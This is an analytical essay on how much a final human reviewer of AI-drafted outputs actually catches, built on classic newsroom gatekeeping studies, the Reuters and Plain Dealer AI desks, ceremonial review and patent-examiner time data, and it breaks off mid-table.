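# What a single final human reviewer contributes when screening AI outputs under volume pressure

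## The last person before release

Many organisations that use AI to write text or make decisions require one person, the final reviewer, to approve each output before it goes out or takes effect. Final reviewers include journalists who check machine-drafted news alerts and doctors who read AI-drafted replies before patients get them. How many errors a reviewer stops depends on how much material arrives, how much of it is bad, what the reviewer can check it against, and whether the reviewer is allowed to reject it in practice.

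Newspapers used a similar arrangement for decades. News agencies sent ready-written stories, called wire copy, to many papers, and an editor at each paper decided which ones readers would see. Researchers began studying these editors closely in 1949. They call such a person a gatekeeper, meaning someone who decides whether an item passes a given point on its way to an audience.

### Two desks

In February 1949, the wire editor of a morning newspaper in the American Midwest chose stories from wire copy sent by the Associated Press, United Press and the International News Service. *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964, a reprint of a 1950 paper) describes him as in his mid-forties, with about 25 years in journalism, at a paper with a circulation of about 30,000. He picked the national and international news for the front page and for the "jump" pages, where front-page stories continue. He also edited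 the copy, wrote the headlines and usually laid out the pages, finishing at about one in the morning.

White uses a Senate hearing on federal aid to education to show how a story reached a desk like this one. Agency reporters and newspaper correspondents at the hearing each decide whether it is worth a story. An agency reporter's version goes to a rewrite man, then to a bureau chief, then to the editors who decide what the agency will send to the papers of a given state. For this paper, the last of those editors worked in Chicago. Anyone along the way could drop or change the story. If it survived, it arrived with the night's other stories, and the wire editor either found room for it or threw it in the waste basket.

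At some desks of the news agency Reuters, AI now drafts alerts from press releases. If a company announces that its chief executive has left, traders will act on the news, so Reuters wants a short alert out within 30 seconds. Reuters staff explained the process to Gupta (2025), in *From lab to newsroom*. About 100,000 releases come in every day, and an AI filter first discards those with no news in them. The rest go to a language model, and an in-house tool called Fact Genie suggests alerts. A journalist reviews and cross-checks the suggestions, then decides whether to publish. This human approval is compulsory, according to *From call centres to newsroom tools* (2025), an article from WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers.

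The check is also quick. Fact Genie scans a document in under five seconds and the first alert often leaves within six, so the journalist has a few seconds at most. Roush (2026), citing a Nieman Lab report, gives six to eight seconds for some financial alerts. Reuters has 250 to 300 journalists on this work and publishes around 100,000 business alerts a month. That is about 15 to 20 per person per working day, or fewer excluding the earnings figures that a machine can handle alone. Not every agency wants a desk like this. In Press Gazette's *News agency bosses Reuters and PA explain differing red line*, an executive of PA, a British agency, answers "No" when asked whether PA would let AI skim a set of press releases and summarise them.

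*A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (Oremus and Nover, 2026) describes a different arrangement, the AI "rewrite desk" at the *Plain Dealer* in Cleveland. A reporter sends typed notes and quotes to a rewrite editor, who prompts an AI tool to turn them into an article. The editor reviews the draft and returns it to the reporter for a final review before publication. The newspaper expects reporters covering suburban counties to file four stories a day this way.

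In Cleveland, the final reviewer can check the draft against their own notes. The Reuters journalist can check the alert against the press release, but can't tell from it whether the company is telling the truth. The wire editor in 1949 could compare the three agencies' versions when all of them had covered the same event. Otherwise he had only the story and his own experience.

### Channels and gates

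The idea of a gatekeeper came out of research on food. The social psychologist Kurt Lewin wanted to know why people eat what they eat, partly to change it. *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change*, Lewin's wartime report of 1943, starts from the observation that once food is on the table, someone in the family eats most of it. Lewin therefore had to explain how food gets to the table. It gets there through channels, such as buying, gardening or home canning, and each channel is a series of steps. "Food does not move by its own impetus," Lewin wrote. A gatekeeper lets it in or keeps it out, and in the buying channel this is often the housewife.

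A chapter in Lewin's posthumous collection *Field Theory in Social Science* (1951) extends the idea to institutions in general. Some gates run on impartial rules, while others are controlled by a person or group with the power to decide between "in" and "out", whose motives then have to be understood. The pressures on an item can also reverse once it is through. A high price keeps a cut of meat out of the shopping basket, but after the housewife has bought it, the same price makes her ensure that nobody wastes it. A university may be strict about admissions and then do everything it can to help weak students along. Lewin briefly adds that this also holds for a news item travelling through a group's communication channels.

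David Manning White built his study on that idea. Reese and Ballinger, who corresponded with White, recount how the study came about in *The Roots of a Sociology of News* (2001). White had got to know Lewin at the University of Iowa and later ran across one of his papers. After a summer on the copy desk of the *Peoria Journal* in 1947, White began comparing how the same agency story appeared in different newspapers. The versions differed, so somebody was evidently making choices. White then recruited the wire editor of the *Peoria Star*, who also taught journalism for him part-time, and called him "Mr. Gates".

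Lewin was interested in the whole channel. White concentrated on the editor at its end, the "terminal gate", and thought him in many respects the most important gatekeeper, because his rejection of a story cancels the work of everyone before him. Reese and Ballinger object that this exaggerates the editor's power by treating him as if he could choose from all the day's events, when he was mostly choosing between similar agency stories. Upstream selection, meaning all the choosing and filtering before an item reaches the final reviewer, had already reduced his options.

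The objection seems right, and it fits Lewin's advice to begin by finding out who the actual gatekeepers are. The AI filter at Reuters is a gate too, and no journalist sees what it rejects. The reversal of pressures may also matter. A filter exists to keep poor material out, but once an item has passed, that is a reason to think it is fine.

### Selection and error-catching

The word "gatekeeping" covers both selection (deciding which of many acceptable items to use) and error-catching (deciding whether an item must be stopped).

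Editors select stories by comparing them, so a decent story that loses its place to a better one would have run on a slower night. Catching errors involves no such ranking, since a false report of someone's death should not run on any night. An editor can select stories with only the items and some sense of the readers, but catching an error usually requires information from outside the item, because an invented quotation can read as smoothly as a real one. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) reports that staff there have found that quotes are what the AI is most likely to get wrong.

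One person can do both jobs in the same few seconds. The Reuters journalist has to judge both whether an alert is worth sending and whether it is correct. In *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*, Ramachandran, the agency's chief technology officer, recalls Fact Genie getting calls of news judgment wrong. That is a failure of selection, because the suggestion might be accurate and still not be news. In many other AI queues, though, software or an earlier decision has settled what to produce, and the final reviewer only has to catch errors. Research on how editors chose among stories applies less directly to those queues.

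### Counting a hundred items

A few measures describe error-catching well enough. The numbers in this table are invented. A hundred items reach a reviewer, and ten of them are bad, meaning the reviewer should stop them.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer stops | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad items | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Good items | 87 | 3 | 90 |
| All | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The error share is the fraction of arriving items that the reviewer should stop, here 10 in 100, or 10%. The catch rate is the fraction of those bad items that the reviewer stops, here 6 in 10, or 60%. A false alarm is a good item that the reviewer stops, and here there are three. The approval rate is the fraction of all items that the reviewer lets through, here 91%.

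These quantities hang together. Write *e* for the error share, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the fraction of good items stopped by mistake. Then

approval rate = 1 − [*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*]

and in the table this is 1 − [0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.033], or 0.91. The formula makes it plain that very different reviewers can have the same approval rate. Someone who stopped nine items picked at random would also approve 91%, but would on average catch about one of the ten bad items and hold up eight good ones. Most systems that log approvals can produce the bottom row of the table automatically. Filling in the top row takes real work, because somebody has to find out which items were bad.

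### Why rejection meant something different in a newsroom

The comparison with Mr. Gates's desk has one large limit. His pages were so small that he had to reject about nine-tenths of the copy that came in. A person who approves AI outputs usually has no cap on approvals and can pass everything.

A high rejection rate in a newsroom does not prove scrutiny, because limited space forces editors to reject most items anyway. Suppose an editor has room for ten of the same hundred items and chooses without regard to accuracy. On average, the editor rejects nine of the ten bad items, a catch rate of 90%, compared with 60% for the reviewer in the table. But the ten published stories still include one bad one on average, so the error share is 10%, the same as it was on the wire. The reviewer in the table rejects only 9% of items and lets 4 bad ones through among 91, an error share of about 4.4%. The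 reviewer's released material is therefore cleaner, even though the editor rejects far more.

A high approval rate for AI outputs doesn't prove that a reviewer is neglecting the work. If 2% of the items in a queue are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. Over a shift of fifty items, the two differ by an average of one rejection.

Rejecting an item also has different consequences. When Mr. Gates dropped a story, another filled its space, but when the approver of AI outputs stops an item, the alert goes out late or the patient waits for an answer. There is some overlap, since a Reuters journalist still picks among suggested alerts and clients can only read so many, but no fixed page size forces the choice. Newspaper research findings about haste or upstream selection may well apply to AI queues, but the raw counts of rejected stories can't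 be used as a benchmark for them.

### Ceremonial review

An organisation can also keep a review step that changes nothing, and *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offers an explanation. Meyer and Rowan argue that many offices, departments and procedures exist because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as the proper way to do things. They call these expectations myths, meaning that people take them for granted as the right means to an end, regardless of evidence about their effects. An organisation that adopts the expected structure gains legitimacy and resources, and is more likely to survive, whether or not the structure works.

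When the expected structure gets in the way of the daily work, organisations often respond by "decoupling" the two, according to Meyer and Rowan. They keep the structure on paper, do the work differently, and avoid looking closely at the gap. Because an inspector may find things that damage the organisation's standing, they keep inspection to a minimum and turn what remains into ceremony. They also tend to avoid figures on results. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates.

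Ceremonial review is a review step that leaves a record, but the same outputs would go out without it. A record with no stopped items is not enough to show that a review is ceremonial, since an honest reviewer with a run of good items would leave the same record.

Some of the pressure that Meyer and Rowan describe is now written into law. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) finds a growing number of American bills with "human-in-the-loop" provisions, which require a person somewhere in an automated process. Washington State passed a law this year that will require a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. An organisation under such a law needs a reviewer whether or not the reviewer catches anything. The review isn't necessarily ceremonial, but the fact that it exists is little evidence of its effect.

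Meyer and Rowan expect more ceremony where results are hard to judge and less where customers can easily inspect what they get. By that reasoning, the review of a news alert is less likely to be ceremonial, because a false report that a chief executive has left would probably come to light within the hour, whereas a patient wrongly refused treatment might never learn of the mistake.

The dispute over the *Plain Dealer* shows how hard it can be to tell from outside whether human review is effective. Articles drafted by the paper's AI desk carry a note that staff have reviewed them. One journalist told Oremus and Nover anonymously that the paper's AI-generated stories have minimal guardrails despite claims of thorough editing. The editor, Chris Quinn, replied that a human reporter and an editor review every one. Both could be right, since staff could review every story and still stop few problems.

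A review step can be ceremonial without anyone acting in bad faith. Meyer and Rowan say that the confidence such ceremony creates "is in no way fraudulent" and may even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts. They take no position on whether such organisations serve society worse overall. The final reviewer in a ceremonial step may read every item carefully but have too little time, information or authority to change what goes out.

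## What the final editor chose and what had already been chosen

The stories Mr. Gates used were in the paper every morning, so White was more curious about the ones Mr. Gates rejected. For the week of 6 to 13 February 1949, Mr. Gates put every rejected dispatch in a large box by his desk instead of the waste basket. At one in the morning, after finishing his pages, he went through the box and wrote on each dispatch why he had rejected it. This added an hour and a half to two hours to his night.

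About 12,000 column inches of wire copy reached the editor that week (White's text has 12,400 and the table 11,910). He used 1,297 of them, about 11%. He noted 1,333 reasons for rejecting the rest. In 423 of them, he dismissed the item itself as not worth reporting. The other 910 mostly concern space, timing, distance or another version of the same story.

| What Mr. Gates wrote | Times |
|---|---|
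| **Item not worth reporting** | **423** |
| Not interesting, or of no interest here | 104 |
| Dull, vague or dragging | 80 |
| "No good", "slop" or "B.S." | 67 |
| Too much on the subject already | 62 |
| Trivial | 55 |
| "Never use" | 23 |
| Propaganda, "too Red" or sour grapes | 18 |
| Wouldn't use, or in poor taste | 14 |
| **Space, timing, distance or a rival version** | **910** |
| No room, or would use if there were room | 640 |
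| Waiting for a later story or more information | 172 |
| Too far away or too regional | 76 |
| Preferred another agency's version | 20 |
| Other | 2 |

White quotes the most colourful notes. One story got "He's too Red". Another, about the Townsend Plan, a Depression-era proposal for old-age pensions, got "Never use this". A third got "Don't care for suicides". White concluded from notes like these that the selection of news is "highly subjective" and rests on the editor's own experiences, attitudes and expectations.

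The counts support that conclusion less well than the quotations do. Politics, taste and standing bans account for 55 of the 1,333 reasons, about 4%. Adding every "no good", "slop" and "B.S." brings the figure to only 9%. Reese and Ballinger similarly complain that later writers have often cited the few blatantly subjective notes as proof of how subjective a gatekeeper can be. Nearly half of the reasons were that there was no room, or that he would have used the item if there had been.

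Room ran out as the night went on. A story with a good chance of making the front page at half past seven might not be worth the space left at eleven, and White found a higher proportion of "no space" notes on later arrivals. Mr. Gates had no say in when the agencies sent their dispatches. On 9 February, 37 of the 247 unused dispatches arrived after he had made up the front page.

### What the notes can't tell

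One episode from that week makes the notes look less reliable. During Cardinal Mindszenty's trial in Communist Hungary, an American cardinal, Samuel Stritch, complained that the news agencies were not giving sources for their daily reports on the trial. All three agencies sent out Stritch's statement, so Mr. Gates rejected it three times in one evening. On the Associated Press version he wrote "Would pass, propaganda itself". On the United Press version he wrote that there was no space and that it was pure propaganda. On the International News Service version, which arrived last, he wrote only "Would pass".

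When White later asked about his prejudices, Mr. Gates listed Truman's economics, daylight saving time, warm beer and "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome". He could easily have cited space when he also disliked a story, so some of the 640 notes about space may be less neutral than they look. Other stories did get space that night, so "no space" means that he preferred those stories, but it doesn't explain why.

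Mr. Gates was also explaining his decisions from memory, at the end of a shift and hours after he had made them, for a man who employed him as a part-time teacher. Where he couldn't recall a reason, he left the copy blank. His notes are decent evidence of which considerations came to mind and roughly how often, but they don't reliably show what caused any one rejection. Walter Gieber found at 16 Wisconsin dailies that editors' explanations can vary more than their choices do.

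The editor's notes contain almost no record of oversights. Only one reads "I missed this one", and he could write that only because he had since noticed the story. A final reviewer of AI outputs could likewise use a log of reasons to explain why items were stopped, but not to count the errors that went unnoticed.

Mr. Gates's choices are better evidence than his notes on the copy. He told White that he went for human interest stories "in a big way", but the inches he used, as a share of the inches he received, do not match that description.

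| Category, 1949 | Inches received | Inches used | Fraction used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 205 | 63 | 31% |
| Farm | 301 | 78 | 26% |
| State politics | 565 | 88 | 16% |
| War | 480 | 72 | 15% |
| Education | 381 | 56 | 15% |
| National economy | 294 | 43 | 15% |
| International economy | 405 | 59 | 15% |
| National politics | 1,722 | 205 | 12% |
| Labour | 650 | 71 | 11% |
| Disaster | 405 | 44 | 11% |
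| International politics | 1,804 | 176 | 10% |
| Crime | 527 | 41 | 8% |
| Human interest | 4,171 | 301 | 7% |
| All | 11,910 | 1,297 | 11% |

Human interest filled more of the editor's pages than any other category, but only because the agencies sent so much of it. He used a smaller fraction of it than of anything else. Duplication probably explains part of this, since White counted the Mindszenty trial as human interest and all three agencies covered it heavily. Still, an inch of science copy was about four times as likely to be used as an inch of human interest copy, and nothing in his answers to White suggested this difference.

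### The same editor with less to refuse

In October 1966 Paul Snider went back to Mr. Gates, who was 63 and still at the same paper. Mr. Gates again saved his rejected copy and wrote his reasons on it, this time for five days. A Swedish government board for psychological defence published a detailed summary of Snider's results, *På återbesök hos Mr Gates* (Spetz, 1967).

He now used 32% of what he received, three times the 1949 fraction, because the paper had dropped two of its three agencies and kept only the Associated Press. He received fewer than 400 inches a day instead of about 1,700. The amount he used had also fallen, from about 185 inches a day to about 126, so the higher approval rate doesn't show that he had become less strict. A large part of the nine-tenths he rejected in 1949 must have been second and third versions of the same events.

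The change also meant he could no longer compare three agencies' accounts and take the best-written one. With only one agency, he sometimes had to rework the copy himself if he wanted the news at all. "No space" was still the most common reason for rejecting a story, at 18%, and four kinds of "waiting" or "later" together made up about the same share.

Other people's decisions affected many of the 1966 figures. Crime, the smallest category in Mr. Gates's 1949 pages, was now the second largest, which Snider attributed to two trials that newspapers across the continent were covering heavily. The front page had to give 35 inches a day to pictures of local men serving in Vietnam, which took about a fifth of the space for text. His paper had also come under the same owner as its evening rival, and the two shared a Saturday edition that could not follow up stories from Friday's evening paper. On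 the Friday of the study, storm damage in Texas made up 35% of the incoming copy, and Mr. Gates had to use it to avoid the evening paper's stories.

Reasons for rejecting a story vary a good deal from desk to desk. Spetz compares Snider's list with one from Peeter-Jaan Kask's Swedish study of foreign dispatches, where "no space" came sixth and accounted for only 4%. Editors in the Swedish study often rejected a dispatch because the paper had used its own correspondent. In a study published in 1991, Glen Bleske repeated the exercise with a woman as the wire editor and reported that "Ms. Gates" chose much as Mr. Gates had.

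### Following the mix

In the 1970s, researchers returned to White's data to compare the mix of stories that came in with the mix that Mr. Gates put in the paper, rather than to study his reasons. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw did this in the *Journal of Communication* (1976), and Paul Hirsch did it a year later. According to Shoemaker and Reese's *Mediating the Message* (1996), Hirsch found that Mr. Gates had selected stories in roughly the same proportions as the wire supplied them. The editor had exercised personal choice, but within a format that the agencies set.

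To measure the match, McCombs and Shaw ranked the categories by how much came in and by how much Mr. Gates used, then correlated the two rankings. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Whitney and Becker, in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*, report that the correlation was .64 for 1949 and .80 for 1966. They say these figures rest on seven categories, but the thirteen categories in the published tables give the same two values, so thirteen is probably right.

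The pattern held at other newspapers too. Gold and Simmons (1965), in *News Selection Patterns Among Iowa Dailies*, studied 24 newspapers that took all their state, national and international news from a single Associated Press circuit. The coefficient of concordance, which measures agreement across a whole set of rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was .915 for the wire's and the newspapers' rankings of 13 news categories.

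A high correlation between the wire's mix of categories and the paper's shows that the editor left the mix more or less alone, not that anybody was steering him. An editor who picked one item in nine at random would, on average, print exactly the same mix as the wire, and the correlation would be close to 1. By that standard .64 is fairly low. Much of the gap comes from crime, which Mr. Gates cut back, and from farm and science news, which he favoured.

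Editors can also produce a matching mix of news categories while choosing very different stories. Guido Stempel studied six small Michigan dailies in 1959 and found that only eight of the 764 wire stories they used appeared in all six. According to Whitney and Becker, Stempel's 1964 study of 21 metropolitan papers found that they differed widely in how much they took from the main Associated Press wire, from 11% of its items at one New York paper to 34% at the Rochester *Times-Union*. Taken together, however, the papers used similar shares of the stories from Washington (22%), the rest of the United States (20%) and abroad (24%). Editors were making real choices between stories, but those choices mostly cancelled out at the level of categories.

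It is harder to say why the mix survived. Editors may have followed the wire's mix, so that a wire with 5% labour news led to a newspaper with 5% labour news. Or agency and newspaper editors may have learned the same idea of what a day's news should look like. Observing ordinary desks can't separate these explanations, because both predict the same newspaper on an ordinary day.

### An experiment with two files

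Whitney and Becker tried to separate the final editor's choices from those already made by changing the mix of wire news. In May 1979 they recruited 46 of the 52 people who selected wire news at the daily newspapers and commercial television stations of Columbus and Dayton, Ohio. Twenty-nine worked for newspapers and 17 for television. They had been choosing wire news for an average of seven and a half years.

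The researchers gathered about 275 news items from newspaper files, four-year-old wire copy and invented stories modelled on both. They left out sport, weather, local news and anything of pressing current interest. Two judges sorted the items into seven categories, and the researchers dropped any item that did not clearly belong to one. Five journalism staff at Ohio State University then rated each item's newsworthiness from 1 to 5, so that neither file would have the better stories within a category.

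Each file had 98 items, about as many as the Associated Press sent in one newspaper cycle, with only the opening paragraph of each story printed on a card. One file had 14 items in every category. The other had the usual kind of mix, from 5 labour stories up to 24 international ones. Every editor chose 21 stories from each file, and about half of them started with the equal one. (*Mediating the Message* describes two separate groups of editors, which is a mistake.)

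| Category | Equal file: offered | Equal file: picked | Usual file: offered | Usual file: picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 14.3% | 11.0% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Accidents and disasters | 14.3% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Crime and vice | 14.3% | 16.0% | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Human interest | 14.3% | 11.7% | 14.3% | 17.9% |
| National | 14.3% | 22.2% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| Political | 14.3% | 9.7% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
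| International | 14.3% | 8.7% | 24.5% | 13.4% |

When editors chose from the equal file, they neither picked about equally from each category nor rebuilt the usual mix, with plenty of international and political news and little about labour. Roughly equal picks would have suggested that they copied whatever mix they received, and rebuilding the usual mix would have suggested that they already had it in mind. The correlation between the usual mix and their picks from the equal file was −.41, which with seven categories is indistinguishable from zero. Their picks from the usual file did track what it contained, with a correlation of .71.

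Whitney and Becker had allowed for this outcome. They proposed that editors treat a normal-looking mix as extra information and follow it, but rely on their own varied judgments when the mix looks strange. They concluded that newsrooms "uncritically accepted" the standard categories of news, and that a few agency editors greatly influenced what local audiences heard about.

That is more than the experiment can support. There were 46 editors, but the correlation compares only seven pairs of numbers. The printed significance level of .037 matches the result of a one-tailed test, which counts only a correlation in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, which allows for either direction, gives about .07, above the usual cut-off of .05. The rank correlation of .62 is not significant at the .05 level on either test.

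Here too, a blindfolded editor picking cards at random from the usual file would track its mix, so the .71 is not evidence of a cue by itself. A cue would show up as editors departing from the mix more when it was equal than when it was usual. They did, but only slightly. They moved about 16% of their picks away from what random picking would give in the equal file and about 11% in the usual file, a difference of roughly one card in a hand of 21.

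In the usual file, the editors' picks departed from the mix they were given almost entirely in international news, which made up 24.5% of the cards and 13.4% of the picks. The correlation rises to .97 when only the other six categories are counted. In the equal file, too, the editors picked only about 60% as many international stories as random picking would have given them. This looks like a shared news value, though Whitney and Becker found little support for shared values.

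They reached that view partly by comparing the percentages picked from the two files, which had almost no correlation (−.05). But those percentages depend on how many cards of each kind were offered, so they would differ even if every editor's tastes stayed the same. Dividing each percentage picked by the percentage offered gives a fairer comparison, because it shows which categories editors favoured. The correlation between the two files is then about .5. Seven categories are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result does weaken the claim that the editors' values played no part.

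Some of the results do support Whitney and Becker's reading. Newspaper and television editors made different choices from the equal file but almost identical ones from the usual file, except in human interest and national news. Editors also agreed more on particular stories in the usual file, where 24 stories were each chosen by at least half of them, compared with seven in the equal file. But the two files contained different stories, so a few obvious choices in one of them could have produced that gap.

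Whitney and Becker took the "usual" mix from the copy that reached Mr. Gates in 1966, at one paper in another state and during the Vietnam War. An Ohio editor in 1979 may not have found that mix especially typical.

The task also left out most of what makes working on a wire desk hard. The editors saw only the opening paragraphs of stories. They chose at the start or end of their working day, with no deadline, no page filling up and nobody waiting for the result. It's reasonable to guess that pressure would have made them follow the mix more closely, but this experiment didn't test that.

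A narrower conclusion still holds and is useful. These editors did not keep a fixed quota for each category, which fits what Mr. Gates told both White and Snider, and they mostly followed the proportions of the stories they received. Someone who judges stories one by one, without keeping a running total, will largely reproduce the mix of whatever comes in, so no hidden influence is needed to explain the pattern.

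### Before the desk

Evidence beyond wire copy also counts against White's picture of the powerful individual editor. In *Individual and Routine Forces in Gatekeeping*, Pamela Shoemaker and three colleagues (2001) compared personal and shared influences on how newspapers covered bills in the US Congress. Editors' judgments of a bill's newsworthiness helped predict how prominently papers covered it, but the reporters' own backgrounds and politics did not. Shoemaker and her colleagues treat newsworthiness as a routine because journalists learn it on the job and largely share it. Someone still has to apply it to each story, but replacing that person with a colleague may change less than White's quotations suggest.

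Dan Berkowitz spent seven weeks in an Indianapolis television newsroom and found six main decision makers behind its two evening broadcasts, rather than a single gatekeeper like Mr. Gates. The figures here come from a summary by Thomas (1990) in *Reviews*. In a related study, Berkowitz had found that the assignment editor, who decides which stories the station will pursue, discarded 77.5% of potential stories before the news day began. Over four weeks, 391 stories survived that stage, and the station broadcast 57.8% of them.

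The two percentages come from separate analyses, so combining them gives only a rough picture. Out of 1,000 potential stories, the assignment editor would drop 775, the rest of the newsroom would drop about 95 more, and about 130 would go on air. Nearly 90% of the rejections would have happened before the day's discussions started. Even if everyone downstream had approved every story they received, only 225 could have aired.

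Decisions about the remaining stories did not follow news values very closely either. Berkowitz scored each story for conflict, timeliness, proximity, significance and the presence of familiar people or institutions. Together, these explained 19.4% of the variation in which stories aired. Staff told Berkowitz that stories had a better chance of airing if they were easier to report. Unplanned events also aired more often than planned ones, at 66.0% against 49.5%.

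*The Gate-Keeper* (Dimmick, 1974) describes the structure behind such figures using sets. *E* is all the events in the world, *X* is those that come to a news organisation's attention, and *Y* is those it publishes. A process Dimmick calls sensing narrows *E* to *X*, and a second, valuation, narrows *X* to *Y*. An event has to get through both to become news, so good judgment about *X* cannot bring in an event that never entered it. Dimmick quotes the television journalist Frank McGee, who often wondered what crucial things were happening on a given day that the newsroom knew nothing about.

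Mr. Gates's farm news is a small example. In 1949 the agencies sent him 301 inches of it and he ran 78, a high proportion for him. In 1966 farm news was 0.4% of what the Associated Press sent, about eight inches in five days, and he ran none. He may have lost interest, but even if he had printed every word, the paper's farm coverage would have shrunk to almost nothing.

A final reviewer can choose among the items that arrive, and may choose very differently from another reviewer. The reviewer can also cut back a whole category, as the Ohio editors did with international news, hold an item until more is known, or pick the best of several versions of the same event. The reviewer usually can't increase the supply of a category. Nor can the reviewer usually notice that an item is missing, because an incomplete queue looks just like a complete one. At Reuters, if the AI filter wrongly discards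 a press release, the journalist who approves alerts has no reason to suspect it. An AI tool that never retrieves the relevant source leaves a similar gap in its draft.

A catch rate covers only the items that reach the reviewer. Someone who stops every bad alert has a catch rate of 100% even if the filter has already lost half of the important news. White was right that the final reviewer's real power lies in stopping items. To find out what upstream selection is losing, though, someone has to keep its rejects and read them, as Mr. Gates did with the box beside his desk.

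## What deadlines and volume did to newsroom checking

Mr. Gates's late-evening "no space" notes were about a page filling up. Too little time can also keep an editor from reading the copy properly, but White collected almost no evidence on that. A study of smaller newspapers a few years later is more useful here because it compared what editors said they kept out of the paper with what got in.

### Sixteen desks in Wisconsin

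In *Across the Desk*, Gieber (1956) studied the editors who handled wire copy at 16 afternoon dailies in Wisconsin. The papers sold between 4,000 and 31,000 copies a day, and the Associated Press was their only news agency. Some of the editors did little besides handle wire copy, while others were also managing editors or ran the sports pages.

Gieber visited the newsrooms in two rounds, watched the editors work and asked them 111 interview questions. He gave them a mock wire file to see what they would choose with no page to fill and no guidance from the agency. They also saved one day's rejected copy and noted why they had rejected it, as Mr. Gates had done. Gieber then measured how much of the agency's output reached print and audited the incoming stories against each editor's stated standards. The audit matters most here because it doesn't rely on the editors' own accounts.

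Together, the 16 papers printed 51% of the items the agency sent, and individual papers printed between 36.7% and 69.4%. The editors told Gieber they had to scan copy under pressure and quickly pass or reject it, and most admitted that error was likely. Nearly all blamed lack of time for how little they edited. They mostly cut paragraphs from the bottom of a story until it fitted. Only one said he still read copy for "more than errors".

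Most of the editors said they worked for "family" newspapers, which had a policy against sensational or salacious crime news. The policy should have been easy to apply, because the editors knew it and could spot a breach just by reading the story. But objectionable copy often got through. The editors said they had no time to police it, and the audit confirmed that it was reaching print. Gieber doesn't give a count, so we can't calculate a catch rate. But editors who let lurid crime stories through are unlikely to have done better at catching wrong figures in dull ones.

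All 16 relied on the agency for accuracy to some degree, and several relied on proofreaders to catch errors in the original copy. But proofreaders mainly compare the type with the copy, so they too could easily miss an agency mistake that the printers had set faithfully.

Eleven of the editors received the wire as punched tape that could run a typesetting machine directly, already in the agency's style. Ten of them said this made the job easier because they no longer had to check for style. Five editors still had to mark copy for their paper's style, which, Gieber noted, gave them some opportunity to review it. The other eleven did little copyreading. Gieber doesn't say outright that these were the eleven with tape, but the numbers fit. If so, the chore of marking style had been making editors look at the text, and the tape removed that chore. An AI draft that arrives clean and correctly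 formatted could have the same effect.

### Time as a reason and as an excuse

Editors who told a researcher they had no time may also have been making an excuse, and Gieber's portraits of individual editors give some reason to doubt them. One editor often switched off the agency's machine at noon, two hours before press time. Another had an easy routine and the study's only full-time assistant, but Gieber found him "lackadaisical" with the wire. An editor who worked fast to put out two of his paper's three daily editions was among the most efficient of the group. Spare time evidently didn't lead to checking by itself, and Gieber thought supervision mattered too.

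The efficient editor is also the study's best evidence that pressure does matter. He tried to choose carefully among crime and accident stories, and the audit found that he succeeded except on days when he had too much space to fill. He and his standards were the same on those days, and only the demand for copy had changed.

Mr. Gates had too much copy for his pages, but many of the Wisconsin editors were under pressure to keep the composing room supplied. At ten of the papers the composing room controlled the flow of copy, and only six editors knew in advance how much space they would have. One explained that he had to produce as much copy as possible to satisfy production, and his job had in effect shrunk to writing headlines. An editor in that position has to find a replacement for every story he rejects.

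That makes the Wisconsin desks a closer comparison than Mr. Gates's desk for many people who approve AI outputs. A target such as the *Plain Dealer*'s four stories a day puts the same pressure on the final reviewer, who falls behind by holding outputs back.

### Hurried stories are different stories

More recent research on reporters has found similar results. Zvi Reich and Yigal Godler (2014) had reporters reconstruct how they had produced 1,023 news items. When time was short, the reporters did less cross-checking and public-relations people were more involved. Justin Lewis, Andrew Williams and Bob Franklin (2008) found that British newspapers relied heavily on agency and public-relations copy at a time when each journalist had to produce more.

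Haste may not have caused the thinner checking, because stories written in a hurry differ from other stories in ways that also affect checking. A company that issues a statement at four in the afternoon creates both the short deadline and the public-relations involvement. A reporter with an exclusive accusation may get an extra week because the story is risky, and will check it harder for the same reason. In both cases, time and checking would be correlated even if time had no effect on checking. The British trend is hard to interpret for a similar reason, because much else about newspapers changed while workloads were rising.

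Aviv Barnoy and Zvi Reich studied verification directly and found that how often reporters verified information was surprisingly stable, while the depth of the checking varied. One call to the press officer who wrote the release counts as verification, as does an afternoon spent comparing documents. If pressure mostly affects depth, a record that a check took place won't show most of the damage. At Reuters, where a journalist must approve every suggested alert, the frequency of review is fixed at 100% and only the depth can change.

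To separate the effect of time from the effect of the story, researchers would need reviewers who receive items more or less at random and whose time per item changes for an unrelated reason. No newsroom study meets both conditions, but the United States Patent Office comes close.

### Patent examiners with half the hours

A patent examiner decides whether an invention deserves a patent. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner must grant it unless they can give a reason to refuse. Examiners need essentially no justification to approve an application, but even a weak rejection takes time to write. They spend an average of 19 hours on each application, sometimes over several years, including reading it, searching for earlier inventions and answering the applicant's arguments.

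Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used an odd feature of the patent office's pay scale. Each promotion cuts the time an examiner has for the same kind of application by roughly 10 to 15%, and the allowance falls by about half from grade GS-7 to GS-14. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within small groups of examiners in the same field, so a promoted examiner should not start receiving better inventions.

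Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications and compared each examiner's record across grades. The table gives the official hours in two fields and how many percentage points the approval rate, across all fields, rose above its GS-7 level.

| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in approval rate | Rise after adjusting for years of experience |
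|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
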